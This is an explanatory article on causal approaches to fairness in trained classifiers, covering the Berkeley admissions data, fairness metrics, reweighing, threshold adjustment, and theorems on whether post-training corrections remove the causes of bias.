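# Causal graphs in retraining and data repair for fair classifiers, and whether corrections after training remove the cause of bias

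## Bias in a trained classifier and the places where it can be corrected

A classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants who are likely to repay and those likely to default. Its developers collect past cases with known outcomes and use a training procedure to find the rule that best reproduces those outcomes. Past discrimination can enter the rule through these cases. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) observe in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that a dataset collected from a biased reality reflects that bias, and that a model trained on it may repeat or even amplify the bias.

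A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which a decision should not improperly depend. If a trained classifier treats groups unfairly, its developers can adjust its decisions, alter the model itself, or change the training data and retrain. Since the late 2010s, some researchers have used causal graphs, which are diagrams showing which variables directly influence others, to choose among these remedies and to find the part of the data that needs changing. It is still unclear whether such remedies remove the cause of the unfairness or only improve the metric that revealed it.

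### Two measures of unfairness

Suppose a lender's classifier has decided on 200 applications, and the lender also knows which applicants would repay, perhaps because it once lent to everyone as an experiment. The figures are invented.

| | Would repay | Approved among them | Would default | Approved among them | Approved in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 60 | 48 | 40 | 8 | 56 |
| 100 women | 40 | 24 | 60 | 6 | 30 |

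Demographic parity means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. This classifier approves 56% of the men and 30% of the women, so it misses demographic parity by 26 percentage points.

Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. Among people who would repay, the classifier approves 48 of 60 men (80%) and 24 of 40 women (60%), so the true positive rates differ. Among people who would default, it approves 20% of men and 10% of women, so the false positive rates differ too. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) also proposed a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which in this example requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay.

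A classifier can meet one standard and fail the other. If the lender had approved 80% of the women who would repay and 20% of those who would default, 44 women would have received loans. Equalized odds would hold exactly, but demographic parity would fail by 12 points because fewer women than men in the table would repay.

Both measures also fail to show how a gap arises, or why there is none. *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical college that admits 32% of its male and 32% of its female applicants, so demographic parity holds. But department A admits 16 of 20 men and 16 of 80 women, while department B admits 16 of 80 men and 16 of 20 women. Each department discriminates heavily, but in opposite directions, so the differences cancel in the totals.

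### Causal graphs and the Berkeley admissions

The standard real example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. For autumn 1973, the graduate division decided on 12,763 applications and admitted 44.3% of the men and 34.6% of the women. (Some retellings, including the one in *Capuchin*, wrongly mention a lawsuit.) Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell analysed the figures in 1975 and found few departments with a significant difference between the sexes. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard for anyone to get into.

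The six largest departments at UC Berkeley admitted 1,198 of 2,691 men (44.5%) and 557 of 1,835 women (30.4%), according to *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*, a page in the manual for the statistics language R.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
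| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |

Departments A and B admitted most of their applicants. About 51% of the men applied to those two departments, compared with 7% of the women. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* calculates what the overall admission rates would have been if men and women had applied to the six departments in the same proportions, with each department's admission rates unchanged. They would have been 39% for men and 43% for women.

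A causal graph makes the reasoning explicit. It has a point for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable may directly influence another, and the arrows never form a loop. For Berkeley, the usual graph has arrows from sex to department, from department to admission, and from sex to admission. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that the real assumptions are in the arrows an analyst leaves out. A missing arrow rules out a direct influence, while a drawn arrow only allows for one.

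The graph also separates observing a variable from setting it. An intervention, written do(X = x), forces the variable X to the value x and removes the arrows into X. Salimi and colleagues illustrate this with a graph in which applicants' hobbies affect both the department they choose and their chance of admission. Applicants who choose computer science have hobbies that are not typical of the whole applicant pool. Under do(department = computer science), everyone in the pool applies there, so the admission rate will generally differ from the rate among those who chose computer science themselves.

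An analyst can use interventions to split a gap between groups into parts. The direct effect runs straight from the protected attribute to the outcome. *Fair Enough?* (2023), a review of the limits of fairness requirements, describes it as the change in admission that results from changing the applicant's sex while keeping the department fixed. The indirect effect runs through intermediate variables. Here the department changes to what it would be for the other sex, and everything else about the decision stays the same.

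Plečko and Bareinboim put numbers on this in a simplified Berkeley with two departments. Let X be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let D be 1 for science and 0 for arts. An applicant chooses science with probability 0.5 + λX and wins admission with probability 0.1 + αX + βD. The gap between men and women then works out as

α + λβ

where α is the direct effect and λβ the indirect one: the extra share of men in science times the extra chance of admission there. Setting α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7 yields 14 points, which matches the gap in the six largest departments, and all of it runs through department choice. But α = 0.14 with λ = 0 yields 14 points as well, and in that world the admissions committees are discriminating outright. The overall rates cannot tell these two worlds apart. A remedy suited to one would be wrong for the other.

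The Berkeley graph does not allow for a spurious effect, the part of a gap that comes from common causes. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this effect with COMPAS, a tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, have used to predict reoffending. It rated non-white defendants as high-risk 9 percentage points more often than white ones. Some of this gap may run through earlier offences, which are intermediate variables in their graph. Some may come from age. Race does not cause age, but if the non-white defendants are younger on average and the tool rates younger people as riskier, a gap between the races still appears. Intervening on race would not change this part because, as *Fair Enough?* notes, it arises causally before the protected attribute.

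This kind of decomposition can give a very different result from Berkeley's. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) examines Adult, a widely used dataset on income, and attributes about 16 points of a 19-point gap between men and women to the direct effect. That figure depends on the assumed graph, because the direct effect includes any influence that bypasses the graph's intermediate variables. Influence through an unrecorded intermediate variable would therefore count as direct.

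Omitting a common cause is a more serious error. In the 1970s, William Kruskal objected to the original Berkeley analysis because a hidden factor, such as state of residence, might affect both the choice of department and admission. Comparing men and women within a department would then not isolate the direct effect of sex on admission. For example, if the few women who applied to department A were much better prepared than the men, equal admission rates there would be a sign of bias against the women.

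In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) addressed the objection by allowing for such a factor. They developed a new statistical test based on inequalities that Judea Pearl published in 1995, which the data must satisfy if sex has no direct effect on admission. The test gave strong evidence that the figures for the six departments satisfy these inequalities. But the same figures also fit models in which sex does have a direct effect, so Bhadane and colleagues call fairness at Berkeley "undecidable" from the available data.

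Their paper includes a formula for how large the direct effect could be in any one department. For department A, the effect could be anywhere from about 84 points against women to about 80 points in their favour. The range is wide because most applicants never applied to department A, and nobody knows how it would have treated them.

### Influences that are allowed and influences that are not

Even an analyst who trusts the simple Berkeley graph has to decide whether the path through department choice is acceptable. Salimi and colleagues leave that judgment to the user of their method, who classifies an attribute as admissible if the protected attribute is allowed to influence the decision through it, and as inadmissible otherwise. They base their own criterion, justifiable fairness, on this distinction. In their version of the Berkeley case, department is admissible and hobbies are not.

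No statistic can determine whether a variable is admissible. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the US Supreme Court considered a company that required a high school diploma for its better-paid jobs. The causal graph has the same shape as Berkeley's, with race in place of sex and the diploma in place of the department. The court found that the requirement disproportionately shut out Black workers and that the business did not need it. In causal fairness terms, it ruled the diploma inadmissible. Department choice could also be inadmissible if, say, the departments that were easier to get into had a reputation for hostility to women.

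### Before, during and after training

Methods for reducing unfairness fall into three families. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training procedure, and post-processing changes the outputs of a trained model.

Reweighing is a simple form of pre-processing. Kamiran and Calders describe it in *Data Preprocessing Techniques for Classification without Discrimination* (2012), alongside methods that relabel or resample records. Each training record receives a weight according to its group and its label. In the notation of Holistic AI, which offers the method in its software library, the weight is

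W = P_exp(group and label) / P_obs(group and label)

The denominator is the observed share of records with that combination. The numerator is the expected share if group and label were unrelated, which is the group's share of the records times the label's share.

Suppose the lender's training data look like its 200 applicants. Women make up half the records and repayments half the labels, so the expected share of records from women who repaid is 0.25. The observed share is 40 in 200, or 0.20, so each of these women gets a weight of 0.25/0.20, or 1.25. Women who defaulted get 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83. The weights are reversed for men. In the weighted data, both groups repay half the time. Reweighing leaves the inputs and labels unchanged, as Liang, Hsieh and Lee stress about their own variant in *A refined reweighing technique for nondiscriminatory classification*.

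In-processing can work by adding a fairness penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = error + λ × gap

The loss is the error plus λ times the gap in approval rates, where λ is now the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with department choice. The lender's classifier is wrong about 42 of 200 people, an error of 0.21, and its gap is 0.26. A second, hypothetical classifier has an error of 0.25 and a gap of 0.10. With λ = 0.1, the lender's classifier has the lower loss, 0.236 against 0.26. With λ = 0.5, the second classifier does, 0.30 against 0.34. The penalty need not target the whole gap. *Counterfactual fairness* (2020), which also starts from the Berkeley example, penalises only the direct effect and not differences that run through legitimate variables.

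The usual example of post-processing is a separate threshold for each group. Most classifiers compute a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. The lender could lower the threshold for women until it approves 32 of the 40 who would repay, which raises their true positive rate to the men's 80% and satisfies equal opportunity. If the lower threshold also approves 15 of the 60 women who would default, equalized odds does not hold, because the false positive rate is 25% for women and 20% for men.

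Hardt, Price and Srebro close such gaps by randomizing the thresholds. For example, the lender could pick one man in twelve at random, ignore his score, and approve him with a probability of 80%. The men's true positive rate stays at 80% and their false positive rate rises to 25%, so equalized odds holds, but the lender makes slightly worse decisions about men. This is post-processing, which *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) defines as altering the output of a fixed model.

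### What "after training" can mean

The three families are grouped by technique, with little regard to when the correction begins. A correction after training is any remedy that begins after someone finds that a trained model is biased, and it can take three forms.

- Adjusting outputs. The makers leave the model alone and change what happens to its scores, as with group-specific thresholds.
- Editing the model. They change some of its internal numbers, or remove parts of it that respond to the protected attribute, without training it again from the start.
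- Changing data and retraining. They repair the training records by altering, adding, removing or reweighting them, and then train a new model.

Retraining of this kind uses pre-processing techniques even though a model already exists. Amsterdam, for example, reweighted its data after finding bias in a model for screening welfare applications. The calculation for reweighing is the same before a first training run and after a failed audit. After the audit, though, developers also have a trained model whose errors they can trace, and causal methods try to use those errors to decide which records to change.

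Developers of large language models use "post-training" for something different, a stage of ordinary training in which they teach a model that has already learned from a large body of text to follow instructions and behave acceptably. They do this whether or not anyone has found a bias.

### Where the unfairness enters

The lender's gap of 26 points could have begun in any of six places.

- Society. Women in the area earn less, and so they really do repay less often. The records are accurate, and the injustice lies in the conditions they describe.
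- Labels. Staff record a woman's late payment as a default sooner than a man's. This is label bias: the recorded outcome misstates repayment, and does so differently for each sex.
- Sampling. The lender only has outcomes for people to whom it lent in the past, and the women among them are few or unusual. This is selection bias.
- Features. The application form measures women's finances poorly, perhaps because older accounts are in a husband's name. Or it contains a proxy, a variable that carries information about sex.
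- Training. The procedure minimises average error, and if most records come from men, it gains more from fitting men well.
- Decision rule. The scores are sound, but the lender applies them with a threshold or a manual override that works against women.

A root cause is the earliest step at which unfairness enters, so the term is meaningful only when that step is named. Reweighing might improve demographic parity in all three of the following cases, but its effect on the root cause differs. If the labels are biased, reweighing may move the data roughly towards the truth. If women repay less because they earn less, it trains the model on a repayment rate that does not yet exist and leaves their wages unchanged. If the unfairness comes from a manual override, reweighing does not affect it.

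Amazon's experimental hiring tool shows how easily a correction can leave the causes of bias in place. According to Salimi and colleagues, the company trained the tool on ten years of recruiting data and noticed by 2015 that it favoured men. Amazon corrected the features by making the system ignore gender, but the past hiring decisions remained in the data and other details of a résumé could still stand in for gender. The company abandoned the project in 2017.

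When the first cause of bias lies in society, a model's developers may be unable to remove it. *A broader view of discrimination*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, discusses a study of Uber drivers in the United States in which women earned 7% less per active hour than men. The study, written partly by current and former Uber employees, attributed the gap to where people drove, how experienced they were and how fast they went, and found no discrimination by customers or by the algorithm that assigns trips. The chapter accepts the figures but disputes the conclusion that discrimination played no part. Women left the platform far more often than men, and if harassment by riders was one reason, the difference in experience is partly a result of discrimination. The remedies it proposes, which include easier reporting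 of harassment, warnings to drivers who speed and safer neighbourhoods, do not involve retraining a model.

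## What mathematical results show about corrections that ignore causes

An auditor who checks a lender's classifier often has only three facts about each past applicant: the person's group, whether the person repaid, and the score. Demographic parity and equalized odds can be calculated from these facts alone. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, which introduced equalized odds, calls such measures "oblivious" because they ignore what the features mean and how the model calculated the score. The paper also proves that every oblivious measure, including equalized odds, gives the same result for two scores that most people would judge differently.

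### Two markets with the same statistics

Hardt, Price and Srebro construct two hypothetical scenarios, which can be pictured as lending markets. In both, half the applicants belong to group A = 1 and half to group A = −1. The outcome Y is 1 if the applicant repays and −1 if the applicant defaults.

In the proxy market, group membership affects repayment. The lender sees a feature X₁ that reveals the group exactly, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. It also sees X₂, such as financial activity, which is related to the group only through repayment. The most accurate score is X₁ + X₂. Including X₁ raises or lowers every applicant's score according to group, which looks like profiling.

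In the wealth market, group membership affects wealth (X₃), and wealth alone determines the chance of repayment. The most accurate score is X₃, which does not use group membership.

With the right numbers, nobody can tell the two markets apart from groups, outcomes and scores. In the proxy market, 88% of group 1 and 12% of group −1 repay, and X₂ equals Y plus noise from a standard normal distribution. By Bayes' rule, an applicant with score r then repays with probability

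1 / (1 + e^(−2r))

whichever group the applicant belongs to. Hardt, Price and Srebro build the wealth market to match. They give X₃ the same distribution within each group as X₁ + X₂ and let the same formula govern repayment. Group, outcome and score then have the same joint distribution in both markets.

Neither score satisfies equalized odds. In both markets, the best score that does is the original score minus A. Suppose two applicants, one from each group, have a score of 0.5 and therefore a 73% chance of repaying. The correction lowers the group 1 applicant's score to −0.5 and raises the other's to 1.5. In the proxy market, this removes the profiling and leaves only X₂. In the wealth market, the two applicants are equally wealthy, and the correction gives them different scores because of their group. A developer who adjusts thresholds after a failed audit would therefore make the same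 adjustment in both markets, undoing profiling in one and introducing it in the other. Hardt, Price and Srebro are willing to defend the second outcome as a kind of affirmative action. It moves the cost of uncertain predictions onto the lender, which can pay for better ones.

Adding columns to the dataset is not enough to identify the correct causal graph. Since X₃ can equal X₁ + X₂, a table with all three features fits both graphs, and a developer would have to know what the columns stand for and which of them influence which. An experiment that changed applicants' wealth could also distinguish the two graphs. The proof relies on carefully chosen distributions, so it does not show how often real cases are this ambiguous. Hardt, Price and Srebro conclude that a failed test is a reason to investigate and that a passed test does not prove fairness.

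### Parity by cancellation

A lender might still hope that closing the gap between groups also removes whatever produced it. A small linear example shows why this can fail. Let X be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let W be income, with

W = cX + personal variation unrelated to sex

score = aX + bW

As in the simplified Berkeley example, the average gap between men and women is the direct effect plus the indirect effect, or a + bc. Suppose c = 1 and repayment depends only on income, so the most accurate score is 2W. The gap is then 2, and all of it comes through income.

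Now the lender requires demographic parity, defined here as equal average scores. Many pairs of weights meet this requirement, which is a + b = 0. The most accurate pair keeps the weight on income at b = 2, because personal differences in income still predict repayment, and sets the weight on sex to a = −2. The gap disappears only because a direct effect of −2 offsets an indirect effect of +2. The corrected score gives a man two points less than a woman with the same income, whereas the original score did not use sex at all.

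The deduction may be reasonable compensation if income is inadmissible, perhaps because employers underpay women, but if income is admissible, the correction has introduced direct discrimination into a model that had none.

Plečko and Bareinboim prove a general version, the Fair Prediction Theorem. It covers causal graphs with a protected attribute, common causes, intermediate variables and an outcome, in which all relationships are linear except the one that determines the protected attribute. The strength of each arrow is a random number between −1 and 1. With probability 1, the most accurate linear predictor that has no gap between the groups has direct, indirect and spurious effects that are not all zero. Since the three effects must add up to zero, at least two of them are nonzero and cancel out.

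In the proof, each possible predictor is a point whose coordinates are its weights. The predictors without a gap form a flat surface, and the predictors with no direct effect form another. Predictors with equal error form ellipsoids around the best unconstrained predictor, and the best predictor without a gap is the point where the smallest ellipsoid to reach the first surface touches it. That point also lies on the second surface only if the arrow strengths exactly satisfy a polynomial equation, which strengths drawn at random almost never do.

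The claim that the effects are "almost never exactly zero" is weak, because an effect of 0.0001 counts as a failure. Plečko and Bareinboim add that, for any number of variables, there is some tolerance around zero such that at most a quarter of random models keep all three effects within it. But their proof gives no usable value for that tolerance, so they estimate the probabilities by simulation. Drawing strengths at random also excludes graphs with missing arrows, because a missing arrow has a strength of exactly zero. And the theorem covers only the most accurate predictor, so it doesn't apply to a lender that gives everyone the same score, which would have no gap and no causal effects.

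The problem appears in real data. Plečko and Bareinboim applied reweighing, group-specific thresholds and an in-processing method to the COMPAS records. Each greatly reduced the gap between white and non-white defendants, but none removed all the causal effects behind it.

Effects can cancel out even without direct discrimination. In another of their examples, a company hires accountants based on a test. Women do better than men of the same age, and older candidates do better than younger ones, but women leave the profession earlier, so the female candidates are younger. An indirect effect of 14 points offsets a spurious effect of the same size, so men and women receive offers at the same rate. That may be acceptable if the women left for careers they preferred, but if employers drove them out, the equal rates hide an injustice.

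Removing every statistical association with sex from the data may not remove the effect of sex on decisions. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a company that makes offers to all men with high test scores, all women with low scores, and half of the remaining applicants. Three quarters of each sex receive an offer. The company then rewrites the women's scores and outcomes together until their joint distribution matches the men's, so that sex is unrelated to either. Sex still has an indirect effect of −12.5 percentage points on offers through the test score, because the rewriting used each woman's outcome to choose her new score. This created a link between score and outcome that the original hiring process did not contain.

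Both remedies need causal assumptions. A developer can replace the single parity constraint with separate constraints that set the direct, indirect and spurious effects to zero during training. Or the developer can repair the data in causal order, first matching the common causes across groups, then the intermediate variables given the repaired common causes, and finally the outcome given both. Both methods let the developer leave an admissible path unchanged.

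In the lending example, if income is admissible, the developer only sets a = 0, which restores the score 2W and the full gap. If income is inadmissible, the separate constraints require a = 0 and b = 0, and everyone gets the same score. Data repair instead subtracts one unit from every man's income, which produces the score 2(W − X), numerically the same as the cancelled score. Sex has no effect on this score if the analyst holds repaired income fixed, but it has two opposite effects if the analyst uses actual income. So even with a correct graph, someone has to decide which version of income should count.

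Some researchers doubt that causal standards add much to parity. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group and everything that depends on group changed accordingly. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects the equivalence, arguing that for any predictor that satisfies parity, one can construct a causal world that fits the data and in which the predictor is not counterfactually fair. For example, the company that favoured high-scoring men and low-scoring women made offers to equal shares of both sexes, but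 some low-scoring women who received offers would not have received them had they been men. Rosenblatt and Witter also found that two simple methods outperformed three algorithms for counterfactual fairness on several datasets, which counts against those algorithms whether or not the equivalence holds.

### Why fair training data can produce unfair predictions

The developer could instead repair the data and retrain. Like other pre-processing methods, this relies on the assumption that a classifier trained on discrimination-free data will make discrimination-free predictions. *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2017) shows that this assumption can fail even when the repair is perfect.

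Their argument starts from simple bookkeeping. In any group, the share of people the classifier approves equals the share with a good outcome, plus the share it wrongly approves, minus the share it wrongly refuses. For the lender's 100 men from the earlier table, that is 60 + 8 − 12 = 56. For the 100 women, it is 40 + 6 − 16 = 30. Subtracting one group from the other gives

gap in predictions = gap in data + error bias

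where the error bias is wrong approvals minus wrong refusals among men, less the same difference among women. Here it is −4 − (−10), or 6 points. The data have a gap of 20 points and the predictions a gap of 26.

Repairing the data to close the gap does not remove the retrained classifier's error bias. A classifier with balanced errors will also reproduce any gap in the data.

Zhang and colleagues extend this from the training records to new applicants. With high probability, the gap among new applicants exceeds the sum of the data gap and the error bias by no more than a margin t. They bound the chance of a larger excess by

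4|H|² e^(−n₁n₂t²/n)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n is their total, and |H| is the number of classifiers among which the training procedure chooses. The bound is very loose. With 10,000 records split evenly and a margin of 5 points, it exceeds 1, and so guarantees nothing, once the procedure has 12 classifiers to choose from. A decision tree procedure normally has vastly more.

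The guarantee also applies only if the developer changes nothing except the labels. New applicants' features are not altered, so a classifier trained on altered features has learned from a different population than the one it will be used on. Zhang and colleagues place reweighing outside the guarantee because it changes how common each kind of applicant is in the training data.

Their algorithm has two phases and a tolerance that the user chooses.

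1. Add the gap in the training data to the error bias of the existing classifier. If the sum is within the tolerance, stop. Otherwise, change labels until the gap in the data is within the tolerance.
2. Train a new classifier on the changed data and compute the sum again. If it is still too large, adjust the classifier's outputs, for example by reversing some of its decisions at random, with a separate probability for each group.

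To test the method, Zhang and colleagues fitted a causal model to the Adult income data, treated it as the true model, and generated training sets from it. Women in this artificial population were 13 percentage points less likely than men to have a high income, and the tolerance was 5 points. The table gives averages over 100 training sets of 10,000 records, with a decision tree as the classifier.

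| Correction | Gap in training data | Gap in predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9 points | 13.8 points |
| Labels changed | 0.02 points | 6.1 points |
| Labels changed, outputs adjusted | 0.02 points | 1.3 points |
| Features changed, outputs adjusted | 0.1 points | 10.7 points |

Changing the labels removed a little over half of the gap in predictions. The rest of the improvement came from reversing decisions at random, a form of post-processing that works the same way whatever caused the errors.

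The theory also makes little use of causality. Zhang and colleagues assume that nothing in the graph influences the protected attribute, that no hidden factor affects two variables, and that every effect of the attribute counts as discrimination. Under these assumptions, their causal measure reduces to the ordinary demographic parity gap. In the Berkeley admissions example, their method would remove the influence of department choice along with any direct discrimination by admissions committees.

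### When the labels carry the inequality

A classifier that predicts every label correctly always satisfies equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro regard as a strength of the criterion. For the lender, such a classifier would approve 60% of the men and 40% of the women. If women repay less often because they earn less, their lower earnings would lead to more refused loans, and the classifier would still satisfy equalized odds exactly.

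In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell divide fairness metrics into "bias preserving" and "bias transforming" ones, according to how the metrics handle existing inequality. They read EU non-discrimination law as aiming to change society as well as to stop ongoing discrimination. They therefore argue that an organisation that uses a bias-preserving metric to make decisions about people may create a presumption of discrimination, and would then have to justify using that metric. They recommend bias-transforming metrics instead.

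Their main example is the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used in 2020 to award A-level grades after the pandemic prevented exams. It fitted each school's grades to the results of its earlier pupils, so strong pupils at historically weak schools could not get grades above that record. This disproportionately affected Black, Asian and minority ethnic pupils. After a public outcry, the authorities raised grades to match teachers' predictions. Wachter and colleagues accept that this fixed the technical fault, but it did nothing about the reasons why some schools had done badly.

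The argument applies both when labels are biased and when they accurately record an injustice in society. If the labels are biased, a classifier scores better on equalized odds by copying their errors, although training with a fairness constraint can still recover the correct classifier in some cases. If the labels are accurate, enforcing a metric that ignores them, such as demographic parity, gives the lender's female applicants more loans, and some of those loans will go to people who default. Whether the extra loans benefit these applicants depends on what a default costs, which no fairness metric measures.

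### The cost of causal constraints

The results so far favour taking causes into account, but Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) prove in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that many causal definitions of fairness also have a serious drawback. Their running example is a college that can admit a limited share of its applicants and knows only their race and test score. The definitions they examine include these three.

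- Counterfactual equalized odds: among applicants who would graduate if admitted, the college admits the same share of each race, and likewise among those who would not.
- Conditional principal fairness: the college admits the same share of each race among applicants who are alike in chosen characteristics and in whether they would graduate, both if admitted and if rejected.
- Path-specific fairness: an applicant's chance of admission would stay the same if race changed along chosen paths in the causal graph. Counterfactual fairness is the version that includes every path.

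Nilforoshan and colleagues compare policies by the number of graduates and the number of admitted students from a disadvantaged group. They assume that people may weigh diversity differently but agree on how to rank applicants within a group. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if there is another feasible policy that all these people prefer. They prove that, for almost every possible population, any policy that satisfies one of the three definitions is strongly Pareto dominated.

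The proof starts with the undominated policies, which all rank applicants within each group and admit those above a group-specific threshold. If admission rates must be equal among applicants who would graduate, the threshold for one group determines the threshold for the other. The limit on places then determines both, so at most one of these policies remains. That policy must also give equal admission rates among applicants who would not graduate. Moving a few of these applicants across a threshold breaks this equality, so it can hold only by coincidence. A similar argument works for the other definitions.

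The result can be more extreme for path-specific fairness. In the college example, the only policy that satisfies it is a lottery that gives every applicant the same chance of admission. Consider the applicant with the highest chance. Fairness requires that chance to equal the average chance they would have had in the other group, taken over the test scores they might have had there. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it is the maximum. If the applicant could have had any test score in the other group, everyone in that group must therefore have the highest chance, and by the same reasoning so must everyone in the applicant's own group. If the data also included age, and age were unrelated to race, the college could select on age but on nothing else.

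Admitting students by lottery can lead to far fewer graduates than another policy would, as an invented example shows. A college has 100 places and 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups. Strong applicants graduate 90% of the time and weak ones 30%. The disadvantaged group has 20 strong applicants and the other group has 60. A lottery admits about 50 people from each group, and about 54 of the 100 graduate. If the college instead admits 51 people from the disadvantaged group, including all 20 strong applicants, and 49 strong applicants from the other group, about 71 graduate. The disadvantaged group also gets about one more place than under the lottery.

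Like the Fair Prediction Theorem, this theorem holds in almost every case, but not all, and does not give the size of the loss, so a policy could be dominated by only a tiny amount. The lottery result also requires the effect of race on test scores to vary between people. If a change of race would shift everyone's score by the same amount, thresholds that differ by that amount satisfy path-specific fairness. This is why the lottery result does not apply to the lending score 2(W − X).

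The problem also affects some definitions that are not causal. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds and note that their argument does not essentially depend on causality. Demographic parity, which ignores causes, can avoid the problem. A college can equalize admission rates by taking the best applicants in each group, and if this means a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group, somebody who values diversity enough would choose that policy.

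Nilforoshan and colleagues would still use causal reasoning, but to predict the consequences of decisions. They propose estimating the effects of admitting different applicants, stating openly how much diversity is worth, and choosing the policy with the best expected results. They acknowledge that both the effects and the preferences are hard to establish. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) supports a similar order of work, warning that developers can mislead themselves if they impose a fairness constraint before examining the attainable trade-offs. In its example, policies with separate rules for each group came close to the best result under a Rawlsian standard of fairness, which gives priority to the worst-off, while the decision-maker kept about 98% of its maximum utility.

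One possible reply is that any moral constraint requires giving something up. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) argues from a causal perspective that fairness and utility almost always conflict, though it acknowledges earlier work that found the conflict negligible in practice. Someone who thinks it wrong for race to affect admission through unequal schooling might tolerate a policy that produces fewer graduates. This reply answers only part of the objection, because the dominated policies can also admit fewer people from the group the constraint was meant to protect.

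A better reply is that whether one policy dominates another depends on the utility function, and graduation records may be biased. If professors mark one group more harshly, a policy that produces more recorded graduates is not clearly better. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) develops the idea that the utility function may be the unfair part of a decision problem. But the paper gives little support to causal constraints, since in one of its examples every policy that satisfies the constraint from counterfactual fairness seems intuitively unfair.

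The lottery also depends on what it means to change someone's race. Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, propose to study a change in how a decision-maker perceives a person's race at a particular moment. If that moment is when the college reads the application, the test score is already fixed. Fairness then requires only that applicants with equal scores have equal chances, so the college can keep selecting by score. But this analysis leaves out any discrimination in the schooling that produced the scores.

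## Changing training data along a causal graph that is known

A developer who has a complete causal graph can try to remove one effect from the training data and leave the rest alone. To do this, the developer needs data to estimate the strength of each arrow and must judge which paths are unfair. The methods differ in how much of the data they change, from the outcome column alone to every record, and in what counts as removing a cause. All of them can fail if the graph is wrong.

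### Changing only the outcomes

Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, start with a lender whose decisions may depend on race directly, through the applicant's zip code, or through income. They treat zip code as inadmissible and income as admissible.

The effect of race along a forbidden path is how much approvals of Black applicants would change if race had the value "white" along that path only. The figures below are invented and leave out income.

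| | Live in area A | Approved in A | Live in area B | Approved in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 70% | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| Black applicants | 30% | 70% | 70% | 40% |

The lender approves 49% of Black applicants. If it treated them as white but where they live stayed the same, it would approve 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% = 59%, so the direct effect is 10 percentage points. If it still treated them as Black but they lived where white applicants live, it would approve 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 40% = 61%, so the indirect effect is 12 percentage points.

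The method repairs the data when either effect exceeds a threshold. Zhang and colleagues use 5 points, a figure they take from British sex discrimination legislation of 1975. The repair changes only the approval probabilities. Among all the sets of probabilities that bring both effects within the threshold, it finds the one that minimises

Σ (P′(v) − P(v))²

where P(v) is the original share of records with a given combination of values and P′(v) is the repaired share. The developer then draws a new dataset from the repaired distribution. In the example, the difference between areas A and B among Black applicants has to shrink from 30 points to 12.5, because 40% of them would change area and 40% of 12.5 is 5. Nobody's address changes.

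Some path effects cannot be calculated even from a correct graph. Suppose race affects education, and education affects the decision both directly, which is allowed, and through zip code, which is not. Calculating the effect through zip code would require the same person to have one level of education on the direct path and a different level on the path through zip code, and no data can show what would happen in that case. In such cases the method deletes the arrow from zip code to the decision.

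Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the Adult income data, with marital status as the inadmissible attribute. They reduced every attribute to two values and inferred the graph with the PC algorithm, which works out arrows from statistical independence among variables. The direct effect of sex on income was 2.5 points, and the effect through marital status was 17.5. The analysis of Adult described earlier used a different graph and attributed most of the gap to the direct effect. A developer who relied on one of these graphs would leave in place most of the bias found with the other.

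The next table compares the repair with three older ones. Disparate impact removal alters the features until sex can no longer be inferred from them, local massaging changes labels, and local preferential sampling resamples records. Effects are in percentage points, and positive values favour men. The predictions come from a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier.

| Repair | Direct, training data | Via marital status, training data | Direct, predictions | Via marital status, predictions | Accuracy |
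|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific repair | 1.3 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 80.5% |
| Disparate impact removal | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 16.7 | 81.5% |
| Local massaging | −14.2 | 28.8 | −12.4 | 27.1 | 76.8% |
| Local preferential sampling | −14.2 | 17.4 | −5.1 | 19.2 | 76.6% |

Local massaging and local preferential sampling left two large effects that partly cancel, roughly as the Fair Prediction Theorem predicts. Disparate impact removal produced clean training data but biased predictions, probably because the test data kept its original features. The path-specific repair avoids this problem by leaving the features unchanged. A classifier's own errors can still bias its predictions when the training data is clean, so Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that this repair can ensure fair predictions.

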